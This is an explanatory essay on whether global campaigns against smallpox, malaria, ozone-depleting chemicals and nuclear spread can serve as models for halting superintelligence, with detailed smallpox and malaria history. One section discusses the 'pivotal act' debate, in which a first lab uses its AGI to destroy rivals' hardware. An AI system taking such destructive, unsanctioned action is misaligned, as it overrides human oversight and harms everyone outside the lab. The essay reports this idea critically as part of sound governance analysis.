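# Global campaigns that ended a threat, and whether they are models for advanced AI

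## What it means to end a threat

Governments and international bodies have organised several worldwide campaigns, each against a single danger. The World Health Organization (WHO) led one against smallpox and another against malaria. States agreed to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, and to keep nuclear weapons from spreading under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Smallpox is gone, and routine vaccination against it has stopped, but malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Industry no longer makes most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, though the rules against them remain in force. Nine states hold nuclear weapons. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite these campaigns as models for dealing with its most advanced forms. Whether the campaigns can serve as models depends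 on whether the goal is to end the danger or to contain it through permanent effort.

Public health has the most careful vocabulary for that difference. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases met to discuss the science of eradication, and its participants distinguished five levels of success. Walter Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets them out with an example of each:

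- Control: deliberate effort brings cases, illness or deaths down to a level that people locally accept, and the effort must continue. Diarrhoeal diseases are the example.
- Elimination of disease: cases of the disease fall to zero in a defined area, and the effort must continue. The example is neonatal tetanus.
- Elimination of infection: the infection itself falls to zero in a defined area, and measures continue so that transmission does not start again. Measles and poliomyelitis are the examples.
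- Eradication: infection falls to zero worldwide and permanently, and nobody needs the measures any more. The example is smallpox.
- Extinction: the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Here Dowdle's entry reads "none".

The work can stop only after eradication. A country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating, because travellers can bring the virus back. Smallpox has been eradicated but has not reached the last level, because laboratories still hold the virus. Eradication can therefore leave some people able to bring the danger back, so the word "permanent" in its definition is partly a forecast of what those people will do.

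Health agencies also use "elimination" when some cases remain. Under one definition published by the Carter Center, an American health charity, a disease is eliminated when it stops being "a public health problem", for instance when leprosy falls below one case per 10,000 people. The same text calls such levels arbitrary. In the Dahlem terms, reaching such a level is control rather than elimination.

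| Case | Aim | Years | Result | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No infection anywhere | 1959–1980, intensified from 1967 | Last natural case in 1977; WHO declared success in 1980 | Eradication |
| Malaria | No infection anywhere | 1955–1969 | Some countries ended transmission; WHO gave up the worldwide deadline | Elimination in some countries, control or less elsewhere |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | End of production and use | Since 1987 | Most production has stopped; limits stay in force | Control, close to elimination |
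| Nuclear weapons | No further spread, and eventual disarmament | Since 1968 | Slower spread; nine states hold weapons | Control |

The last column uses the terms somewhat loosely. Dowdle allows control and elimination to cover non-infectious diseases, but for chemicals and warheads the terms are only analogies. The starting dates are also a matter of choice. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* begins the ozone story two years earlier, with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which obliged states to cooperate on future measures but required no direct action.

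### Why people concerned with AI look at these cases

AI researchers look to these precedents because they see a danger in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argues that such a system would threaten people everywhere, wherever it was built, so a treaty against it would have to cover the whole world. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. He compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog, and would rather brake early because nobody knows where the edge is.

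Superintelligence does not yet exist. Regulators currently deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. Some writers define it by dangerous capabilities, some governments define it by the amount of computation behind a model, and some critics dismiss the phrase as hype. The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used a relative test, under which a system belongs to the frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A campaign that relied on this test would cover different systems every year, whereas the smallpox vaccinators dealt with the same virus in 1977 as in 1967.

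Training compute is the number of operations developers use to train a model. It appeals to regulators because they can measure it. But it is an input, and the danger can grow while the input stays fixed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling on compute would not pause AI, since better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Bengio and colleagues add that developers increasingly improve performance after the initial training, for example by letting a model use more computing power when answering.

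Training an AI model produces a set of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numbers that define how a model behaves and capture what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight, and others can reuse and modify it. Training takes specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but copying the weights takes neither, so a finished model can be copied more like a text than a warhead.

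None of this much resembles the eradication of smallpox, and Scher draws only a modest conclusion from history. He argues that states have done comparable things before, so nobody should dismiss limits on AI as unthinkable. He cites the American–Soviet arms agreements, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Montreal Protocol and the NPT, which he describes as a bargain in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and the other states forgo them in return for being allowed to use nuclear power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, likewise argues that precedents show such mechanisms are feasible but do not establish whether they would work for AI.

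Scher also lists ways the comparisons fail. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. AI's benefits and dangers come largely from the same technology, and there is far less agreement that it is dangerous. There is also more money in AI. Scher compares a market of about $10 billion for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. Comparing a market with a company's stock market value exaggerates the gap, and his own rough estimate is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was. However, governments would have less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one if they believed that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its makers too, whereas a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage.

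Other writers put more weight on the precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty, each with its own inspectors, the strongest models for enforceable limits on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the usual objections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects under the NPT, has had trouble with enforcement, and that AI moves faster than such institutions respond. The nuclear regime has also only ever achieved control, as the table shows.

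### One actor or many

People who expect AI to become dangerous have an older dispute about whether to hope for a campaign by many states at all. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, took it up in two essays in 2022. The first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, addresses an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely let other projects continue, one of them would probably build it unsafely. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

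Critch accepts both premises, though he would say that it is "the world" that lets other projects continue. He rejects the conclusion because he thinks a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

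In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch defines a pivotal act as a single large act by one person, institution or AI system that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In a pivotal process, many institutions and states together bring about the same change.

Critch's main argument against the act is that intending it does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals has to hire people who are willing to do that. Other institutions will not trust these people, and as the staff grows they will have trouble trusting one another. Rivals who learn of the plan will be afraid, which will lead them to hurry and take risks. If the laboratory does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops it. A process avoids much of this because it changes the world piecemeal. Critch does want humanity to have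 some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning it. He thinks a process is safer and more practical to attempt, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

Critch's example of an outcome that a process might deliver was an "AI immune system", which combined a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the pulse emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused. His own usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, and he said he chose it to be frank that such acts are frightening.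 Nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until he described it in as much detail.

This is a weak objection to the distinction itself, since Critch had said that the example needed much more detail and that he was using it only to show how an outcome might come about. But it is a good question to ask of any process. A campaign by many states still has to deal with the state that will not join, and calling for "many actors" does not explain how. A commenter on the first essay had made the related point that a person who cannot persuade the United Nations to care gains nothing by declaring the problem to be the United Nations' job. Another commenter, on Critch's second essay, distinguished two senses of "safer". A cautious policy may cause less harm itself but still be followed by more, as when American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic.

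MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which states would jointly ban superintelligence. They might respond to outsiders who build it with sanctions, restrictions on assets and, if all else fails, narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities concerned. Signatories would not have to take part in enforcement against non-members, but they would have to assist or at least not impede it. The proposal answers Yudkowsky's question about violence, but not the commenter's question about whether governments can be brought to agree. The four past campaigns are relevant evidence on that second question because many states carried out each of them.

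### What "zero" could mean for AI

Ending smallpox had only one meaning, that no one anywhere was infected. Ending the threat from advanced AI could mean at least three things, each of which calls for a different campaign.

Zero could mean that nobody builds a dangerous system, which is the aim of a ban. The chips, the published methods and the people who understand them would remain, so the ban would have to last as long as they did. Even with perfect compliance, the result would be more like a country without measles than a world without smallpox. Finke notes that some authors want certain levels of AI never to be developed, which would mean an agreement with no provision for relaxing its limits.

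In a stronger sense, ending the threat would mean that nobody can build advanced AI. That would require removing the knowledge as well as the hardware, which is closer to what disease control calls extinction, a level that even smallpox has not reached. Burning every GPU would work only briefly if factories and engineers could make more. Where chips are available, capacity can return quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took about four months.

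Zero could also mean that developers can build such systems safely. The technology would remain without the danger, as refrigerators remained after the chemicals that once cooled them were replaced. Finke discusses several signs that developers had reached this point, including expert consensus that alignment methods (ways of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) work, or mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements. He also warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the letter of any such condition rather than its intent. And a safe method protects nobody from a developer who does not use it, which is the second premise of the argument Critch was answering. This kind of zero therefore requires everyone to adopt a safe method, either because it is cheap and good enough or because somebody forces them to.

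The first and third meanings can apply in turn, as when a ban holds until safe methods exist. According to Finke, most proposed limits on AI are meant to end eventually.

### The features to test

Dowdle gives three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to interrupt transmission, practical tests that detect infection, and an agent that depends on humans, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. He adds that the strategy must first be shown to work in a limited area, and that political commitment must last throughout. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and financial help that made joining attractive to developing countries. It adds that AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves more varied actors, and has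 more immediate competitive stakes.

These accounts, together with the nuclear case, suggest six features to test. The most basic is a tool that stops the harm when people use it properly, as the smallpox vaccine did. The second is a substitute, which matters when the danger comes with a product people want, because it is much easier to give up a chemical when another does the same job. The third is dependence on a few suppliers or a scarce material, which lets a campaign act at those points instead of reaching every user. The fourth is incentives for states to join and stay, which matter more when a single holdout can undo the result. The fifth is verification, which lets states check one another using evidence instead of relying on trust. The sixth is what remains afterwards, whether virus in a freezer, old equipment, trained people or published knowledge. This determines how easily the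 danger could return and whether anyone can safely stop watching for it.

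## Smallpox: finding and containing every outbreak

*Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the history of the campaign published by WHO, estimates that 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in 1967 and that probably 1.5 to 2 million of them died. D.A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, directed the campaign. The disease stopped spreading before the end of 1977. A vaccine had existed since the 1790s, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Smallpox also had a combination of weaknesses that no other human infection shares, and health workers learned during the campaign how much they could achieve by tackling outbreaks one at a time.

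### Why smallpox could be eradicated

Only humans carried variola, the smallpox virus. If monkeys or rodents had carried it too, people could have caught it from them after the last human case. When the main campaign began, nobody was certain that only humans carried the virus, so researchers had to rule out an animal source while the campaign was running. They also had to establish that monkeypox, a related infection that looks much like smallpox, did not seriously threaten the programme.

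Smallpox survivors did not go on carrying the virus, and people who were infected without falling ill did not pass it on, so everyone who spread it was visibly sick. Villagers could recognise the rash themselves, although a severe case of chickenpox might mislead them. Breman (2021) explains in *Smallpox* that smallpox spots were thickest on the outer parts of the body and all at the same stage, while chickenpox spots cluster towards the trunk.

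Smallpox also spread slowly. Fenner and colleagues report that, in the field, only people with a rash infected others, and usually only a few people in close face-to-face contact. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) qualifies this, noting that sores on the mucous membranes released some virus before the rash appeared. Either way, 10 to 14 days passed between one generation of patients and the next, which gave a team time to arrive. Survivors were immune for life, so the virus had to keep reaching new people.

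One dose of smallpox vaccine protected for years. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute developed a commercial method of freeze-drying the vaccine. The dried vaccine withstood 37°C for more than a month, so teams could carry it through the tropics without refrigeration. A successful vaccination raised a pustule within about a week and then left a scar, so even an untrained inspector could check a vaccinator's work by looking at people's arms.

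In 1967, however, few endemic countries (those where smallpox was constantly present) had such a vaccine. Breman reports that no more than 10% of the vaccine they used met WHO's requirements. In India and in West and Central Africa, health services had recorded more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet smallpox was still spreading widely. WHO arranged for laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands to test batches independently and sent experts to help producers. According to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), all the vaccine met the standard by 1973. A new forked needle, which held a drop of vaccine between its prongs, needed only a quarter of the usual dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day.

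### How many people must be immune

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that people mix at random. Then a share p of those infections never happens, and one case infects on average

R = R0(1 − p)

other people. The disease dies out if R stays below 1, which requires

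p > 1 − 1/R0.

With R0 = 5, more than 80% of people must be immune. If a vaccine works in 95% of people, a country has to vaccinate about 84% of its population to reach that threshold. If it works in half, vaccinating everybody would make only 50% immune.

The campaign also set 80% as its target for mass vaccination, but the match is a coincidence. Fenner and colleagues write that the figure had no epidemiological basis. Planners chose it because they thought a well-run programme could reach it.

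Surveillance and containment means finding each outbreak and vaccinating and isolating around it. It can end transmission below the threshold because it prevents infections that general immunity has not already prevented. If teams prevent a share q of these, by acting around the cases they find, then

R = R0(1 − p)(1 − q).

With R0 = 5 and half the population immune, each case would infect 2.5 others without containment. To bring that below 1, q, the share of these infections that containment prevents, must exceed 0.6. If teams find three quarters of outbreaks in time and prevent 80% of further infections in each, q is exactly 0.6 and the number of new cases stays steady. To make it fall, they must find more outbreaks in time or prevent more infections in each.

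This calculation is simplified, and the R0 of 5 is only an example. People do not mix at random, and R0 is higher where they live close together. The formula can be very misleading, as it is for India. Fenner and colleagues estimated that more than three quarters of people there were fully or partly immune, as in Indonesia and Pakistan. On the figures above, containment would then have needed to prevent only a fifth of the remaining infections, yet northern India turned out to be one of the hardest places in the world to clear of smallpox.

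### The proposal and the slow years

The Soviet Union returned to WHO in the late 1950s after several years away. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet government had its own reason to want this, since outbreaks kept occurring in its southern republics. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, approved the proposal unanimously in 1959. Henderson attributes the warm reception partly to other countries' wish to welcome the Soviet Union back.

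About 60% of the world's population then lived in areas where smallpox was endemic. The Assembly set aside no money for the task, and until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on it. Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa had mainly variola minor, a mild form that killed few people, and their health ministries had more urgent problems. Several large countries, including China, did not take part in WHO. Some countries eliminated smallpox in these years, but epidemics remained frequent elsewhere.

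In 1966 the Director-General, Marcolino Candau, presented a ten-year plan because the Assembly had asked him for one, though he did not believe eradication was possible. The malaria campaign was in trouble and using a large part of WHO's money, and many delegates did not want a second campaign. Delegates spent three days debating the plan, which would cost WHO $2.4 million a year. It needed 58 votes and received 60, according to an interview with Henderson. The votes of 18 West African countries, which had joined an American-funded smallpox programme, may well have decided the matter. Henderson says in the same interview that their full support had already made a favourable decision "a certainty", which is too strong a claim given the margin of two votes.

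### From mass vaccination to containment

The intensified programme began on 1 January 1967, when smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories. The plan combined mass vaccination with surveillance and containment, and WHO expected vaccination to come first. In countries that reported more than 5 cases per 100,000 people, staff were to investigate only major outbreaks until they had finished vaccinating an area.

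William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine to proceed in that order, so he and local staff looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. Henderson recalled in Healio (2013), a medical news service, that these limited measures stopped outbreaks quickly and showed that smallpox was much less contagious than many people had believed. Foege (2011) opens his memoir by comparing the method to fighting a house fire, where nobody wastes time wetting the houses nearby. The method was already in WHO's plan, and Breman says that the Nigerian teams "rediscovered and refined" it. Foege's teams showed that it did not have to wait for mass vaccination.

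In most endemic countries, half or more of the people already had vaccination scars. Cases were far more numerous than the reports suggested, but they clustered in small areas. In Brazil, investigators who followed up a reported case found 50 others on average. Even poor countries had many health posts that could report cases. WHO had instead expected little immunity, cases scattered too widely to chase, and hardly any clinics to report them.

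Fenner and colleagues also give a calculation that made the task look manageable. If two weeks pass between cases, a single unbroken chain of infection produces at least 25 to 50 cases in a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has no more than 10 to 20 chains, few enough for staff to try to find and break each one. The low season was the best time to do this, because few villages were infected and each outbreak a team stopped meant fewer cases in the next high season.

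Programme directors were slow to accept this. Many described cases as "sporadic" when they meant that nobody had found the source. Northern Nigeria, the most heavily infected part of West Africa, did not take part when Foege and his colleagues tried to spread the method from 1968. A.R. Rao stopped transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but could not persuade the other states to copy him. Some enthusiasts went too far and wanted to end mass vaccination altogether. Henderson disagreed, because many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967, when containment was still rare. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi later eliminated it with good vaccine before they had set up containment programmes.

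### A containment operation

The early operations were quick and incomplete. Teams vaccinated during the day, when many people were away from home, and one or more further rounds of cases often followed before the outbreak ended. In Africa and South America this was usually good enough. For the last endemic countries, mainly in Asia, staff developed a stricter routine. Breman and Fenner and colleagues describe its parts:

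1. A search worker or health post reports a suspected case, and a team sets out. From 1974 the programme aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containment within 48 hours of discovery.
2. The team isolates the patient at or near home. The programme supplies food and pays a guard to stay day and night until the scabs have fallen off.
3. The team lists everyone who has been in close contact with the patient since the illness began, and vaccinates them.
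4. Staff map and count the households in villages within 5 km and use the lists to make sure that they have vaccinated everyone. They call early in the morning and in the evening to catch people who work away from home.
5. They ask where the patient caught smallpox and where he or she has been since, and alert the health authorities in those places by telegram or telephone.
6. They visit nearby markets, schools and other meeting places to look for more cases and to vaccinate.

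No new case should appear more than 17 days after containment begins. Breman gives the incubation period as 14 to 17 days, so anyone who falls ill later probably caught the disease after the team arrived.

Staff kept patients out of hospital because there was no effective treatment and patients could infect others there. Hospitals often put smallpox patients in wards with other people, let visitors come and go, and left their own employees unvaccinated, so programme workers called them "smallpox transmission hospitals".

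### The last endemic areas

Seventeen of 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox within two years. The last case in the Americas occurred in April 1971. By September 1973, smallpox was endemic in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

In India the main obstacle was finding the cases. Supervisors treated a case as proof that the local vaccinators had done their job badly, so health units hid cases. The reports they did send passed through several offices and usually arrived too late. Infection also travelled a long way. Teams traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, and 18% had come from another state. In Ethiopia only 2% had come from outside the region.

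The programme therefore stopped relying on reports. More than 120,000 Indian health workers took part in each national search, visiting every village in a state within seven to ten days and, from autumn 1974, every house. Each worker showed a card with a picture of a smallpox patient, asked whether anyone had seen such a rash, and explained where to report a case and what reward the programme would pay. Staff from other health programmes had already been travelling between villages, but few reported much smallpox until there was a reward. According to Henderson, children aged 8 to 12 were the best informants because they knew nearly everything that happened in their villages and were happy to talk about it.

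After the first search, supervisors reported that their staff had covered 90% of villages. Separate teams found the true figure was less than half. From then on, independent assessors revisited 5 to 20% of localities and came to favour the poorest and most remote, where a careless worker was least likely to have gone. If a search had reached less than 85% of an area, later 90%, the staff had to repeat it. The assessors asked people whether a worker had visited and whether they knew the amount of the reward. In India they visited 3 million households after each search. India recorded its last case little more than 18 months after the searches began.

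Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and India, Nepal and Bangladesh did so in 1975. Bangladesh had already been free of smallpox in 1970, but refugees brought the disease back after the war of independence. Rahima Banu, a small girl in Bangladesh, survived the world's last naturally occurring case of variola major, the severe form of smallpox, according to *Zero Smallpox Issue*, a newsletter of the American public health agency CDC.

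Variola minor persisted in Ethiopia, which had a civil war and few roads. Local volunteers and staff in helicopters contained the last outbreak there in August 1976, but by then refugees had carried the virus into Somalia. The Somali government suppressed reports of it in 1976, as Iran had done from 1970 to 1972 and Iraq in 1971 and 1972. Fenner and colleagues note that all three countries had for a time been considered free of endemic smallpox. The last natural case, on 26 October 1977, was that of Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital worker in the Somali town of Merka. According to the CDC, a WHO team led by Jason Weisfeld and Karl Markvart searched for other cases and vaccinated people around him, and confirmed that the chain of transmission had ended.

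### Proving that smallpox was gone

Countries would gain the full benefit of eradication only when they stopped vaccinating, and they would stop only if they believed that every other country was free of smallpox. They had reason to doubt this after what Iran, Iraq and Somalia had done. In 1971 WHO decided that independent international commissions of scientists should judge whether each endemic area was free of the disease, no sooner than two years after its last known case. WHO deliberately included sceptics on the commissions.

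The country first wrote a report setting out its evidence that smallpox was gone. Having to write it gave officials a reason to keep looking for smallpox after the last case, when they were tempted to spend the money on something else. The commission then travelled through the country to decide whether the health service would have noticed smallpox if it had been there. In 1974, Indonesia let the visiting commission go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries followed that example. A commission that was not satisfied could ask the country to do more work.

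Much of the evidence concerned the quality of the search. Health offices kept rumour registers, which are logs of reported suspected cases. Countries continued to offer the reward, and surveyors measured how many people knew about it. Search workers also had to report chickenpox, measles and any death with a rash. If an area reported few such illnesses, special teams searched it again, since its staff had probably not been looking hard. Laboratories tested about 17,000 specimens from suspicious cases between 1977 and 1980.

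Pockmark surveys looked into the past. Smallpox often scarred the face for life, so a scarred child who was born after a country's supposed last case would show that the disease had gone on spreading. Breman gives the results for India in 1977:

| Group | National surveys: people examined | With pockmarks | Commission: people examined | With pockmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool children | 271,897 | 0 | 3,139 | 0 |
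| School-age children | 224,297 | 38 | 26,665 | 18 |
| Adults | 1,451,125 | 650 | 14,307 | 94 |

Everyone with scars had caught smallpox before 1975. The important result is that neither survey found scars among the youngest children, but the two surveys are not equally strong evidence. As a rule of thumb, finding nothing in a random sample of n people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in n, which is roughly 1 child in 90,000 for the national survey but only about 1 in 1,000 for the commission's sample. The commission also found scars about 15 times as often among adults as the national surveyors did. It may have gone to places that had suffered more, or the national surveyors may have missed scars. If they missed scars, their result for the youngest children is less reassuring than the sample size suggests. The surveys were persuasive mainly in combination with two years of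 searches and rewards that had produced no case.

Commissions visited 79 of the world's 200 countries and territories, and the other 121 submitted statements. A global commission concluded in December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly accepted its finding in May 1980. Nearly all countries then ended routine vaccination.

### How close the campaign came to failing

Henderson denied for decades that smallpox had been bound to disappear, even though it was a visible, slow-moving disease with an excellent vaccine. He says in *Eradication* that the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", and he told Klepac that success had "hung in the balance on many occasions". Both times he was arguing against hasty new eradication campaigns, so he had a reason to stress the difficulties. The WHO history also describes success as uncertain to the end, but it does not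 independently confirm his view, because he helped to write it.

The documents on money are better evidence because they date from the time. The 1966 plan projected $48.5 million in international support over ten years. The programme eventually used about $98 million, and the endemic countries spent perhaps another $200 million. But the money came late. Cash donations to WHO for smallpox from 1967 to 1973 totalled $79,500. In 1970 Henderson calculated that WHO's office for the Americas, where smallpox had almost gone, could hardly spend more than $300,000 of the $569,000 due to it for the following year. The regional director agreed but wanted to keep his budget steady, and the office kept the money. By January 1975 WHO had cut its smallpox allocations by 29% while appealing to governments for special donations. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson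 wrote that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May.

Yet smallpox was easy to eliminate in many places. By the end of 1971 it had disappeared from all but three countries of eastern and southern Africa, even from some with poor programmes. Mistakes were also reversible. When Bangladesh became infected again, the same vaccine worked as well as it had the first time.

The troubles Henderson describes were mostly failures of money, politics and reporting, and the biology of smallpox allowed the campaign to recover from each of them. With worse luck, it would probably still have been able to finish, but later. However, the virus had been just as vulnerable between 1959 and 1966, when the effort achieved little, and finishing late was also risky. Fenner and colleagues found that governments and agencies rarely stayed interested for much more than five or six years. A ten-year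 delay would also have taken the campaign into the AIDS epidemic with a live vaccine that, as Meyer and colleagues note, could cause severe illness in people with weakened immune systems.

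## Why the malaria eradication programme of 1955–1969 failed

WHO was already running a campaign against malaria when it took on smallpox. At its 1955 meeting in Mexico, the World Health Assembly had launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme because a new insecticide, DDT, seemed to work wherever anyone tried it. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that some countries could not get rid of malaria in the short term. By then the programme had helped to free much of the temperate world and many islands from the disease, but it had barely begun in tropical Africa.

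### How malaria spreads, and why DDT looked sufficient

The parasite *Plasmodium* causes malaria, and *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry it between people. Malaria lacks most of the features that made smallpox easy to trace. People can carry the parasite without feeling ill, one common species of it can cause relapses, and people who recover can catch malaria again. But the parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for some days before the mosquito can pass it on, so a mosquito that dies sooner can't infect anyone.

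Many of the mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on indoor walls after feeding. In the 1930s, health workers sprayed walls with pyrethrum, but had to respray them every week. DDT lasted six months to a year, so a national programme could cover large rural areas.

George Macdonald, a British malariologist, explained in the 1950s why killing adult mosquitoes was so effective. Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, describe how WHO entomologists later turned the mosquito part of his theory into a quantity called vectorial capacity. It is the number of infective bites that will eventually come from all the mosquitoes that bite one fully infectious person on one day:

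C = m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

- m is the number of mosquitoes per person.
- a is the number of times a mosquito bites a human per day.
- p is the probability that a mosquito survives one day.
- n is the number of days before an infected mosquito becomes infectious.

Each person receives *ma* bites a day. Of the mosquitoes that bite an infectious person, a share *pⁿ* live long enough to become infectious. These live another 1/(−ln *p*) days on average, and each bites *a* people a day. The biting rate *a* appears twice because a mosquito must bite once to pick up the parasite and again to transmit it, as *An experimental hut study to quantify the effect of DDT* explains.

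Suppose the parasite takes 10 days to develop in the mosquito (n = 10) and 90% of mosquitoes survive each day. About 35% live long enough to become infectious, and these have on average another 9.5 days in which to bite. If DDT cuts daily survival to 70%, only 2.8% live long enough, and they have on average another 2.8 days. Transmission falls about 42-fold. Draining marshes would have to remove almost 98% of the mosquitoes to achieve the same reduction, because C is only proportional to m, the number of mosquitoes per person.

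R0 is C multiplied by the share of infective bites that cause an infection and by the number of days a person stays infectious. Spraying changes neither, so R0 also falls 42-fold. An R0 of 10 drops to about 0.24 and malaria dies out, but an R0 of 1,000 drops only to about 24 and malaria continues. To bring an R0 of 1,000 below 1, DDT would have to cut mosquitoes' daily survival below about 0.54, so that nearly half died each day. Macdonald concluded that stopping transmission would be much easier where there was little of it, according to *The role of mathematical modelling in guiding the science and economics*.

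### A campaign with a deadline

The plan relied heavily on what had happened in Greece. Spraying had almost completely stopped transmission in some areas, and malaria did not necessarily return when the spraying ended. But in 1951 mosquitoes resistant to DDT appeared there. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) reports that planners based a time limit on this experience, because they thought five years of spraying would stop transmission and that resistance would become more likely after that.

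Supporters argued that resistance was a reason to hurry, since the world might soon lose its best weapon. They also expected eradication to be cheaper in the long run than permanent control. Opponents doubted that eradication was feasible in vast areas with poor communications and no public health system. They also warned that people protected from malaria would lose their immunity and be in danger if the spraying had to stop.

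WHO's expert committee designed the campaign in 1956, with Macdonald drafting as its rapporteur. It defined eradication as ending transmission and removing the remaining infections "in a campaign limited in time", so thoroughly that transmission did not resume afterwards. WHO also used the word for success in a single country, which in the Dahlem terms is elimination. Each country was to go through four phases:

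| Phase | Work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a national malaria eradication service | When total-coverage spraying begins |
| Attack | Spray the inside of every house in the malarious area | When surveillance confirms that transmission has stopped, which planners expected by the fourth year |
| Consolidation | Stop spraying, and find and deal with every remaining case | After three years without a locally acquired case |
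| Maintenance | The ordinary health service watches for imported cases | When malaria is gone worldwide |

The programme was most vulnerable when it moved from the attack phase to the consolidation phase and spraying stopped. Spraying had kept R0 low, but without it the mosquitoes could recover, and a single infected traveller might start an epidemic unless health workers found the infection first.

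The committee first advised managers to search harder for cases once the number had fallen to "manageable proportions". Managers thought this too vague and asked for figures. One of the figures the committee gave them was fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, which it later tightened to 0.1. In a country of 10 million people, the first figure allowed up to 5,000 cases. José Nájera, who had worked on malaria for WHO, wrote with González-Silva and Alonso in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (2011) that managers soon treated these figures as thresholds for entering the next phase, although the committee had told them to take account of what local services could do.

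### Resistance and mosquitoes that avoided the walls

Resistance to DDT made mosquito control more expensive, because DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, but it did not usually make control impossible. In Nicaragua, mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and dieldrin when the country's programme was already short of money. The programme failed in 1960, and malaria returned to its original level.

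Cohen, Smith and colleagues (*Malaria resurgence*, 2012) looked for every documented case in which malaria rose again after a programme had reduced it. They found 75, in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Of these, 68 (91%) were attributed in reports to a weakened programme, and only 24 (32%) to resistance in mosquitoes or parasites. Many were attributed to several causes.

This is good reason to doubt that resistance alone caused the programme to fail, but the figures have two weaknesses. Only 16% of the suggested causes came with an in-depth analysis. The review also covers only resurgences, so it leaves out places where DDT never worked well enough to reduce malaria. Its results are therefore better evidence of why some countries lost their gains than of why others never made any.

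In southern Mexico some mosquitoes avoided the insecticide. The programme recognised that it had "problem areas" only after researchers confirmed this in the mid-1960s. Even a few such mosquitoes can greatly weaken the effect of spraying. Suppose, in the example above, that one mosquito in ten always rests outdoors and keeps its daily survival of 0.9, while survival among the rest drops to 0.7. Transmission then falls about eightfold instead of 42-fold. An R0 of 10 falls to about 1.2, so malaria persists even if the team sprays every house perfectly.

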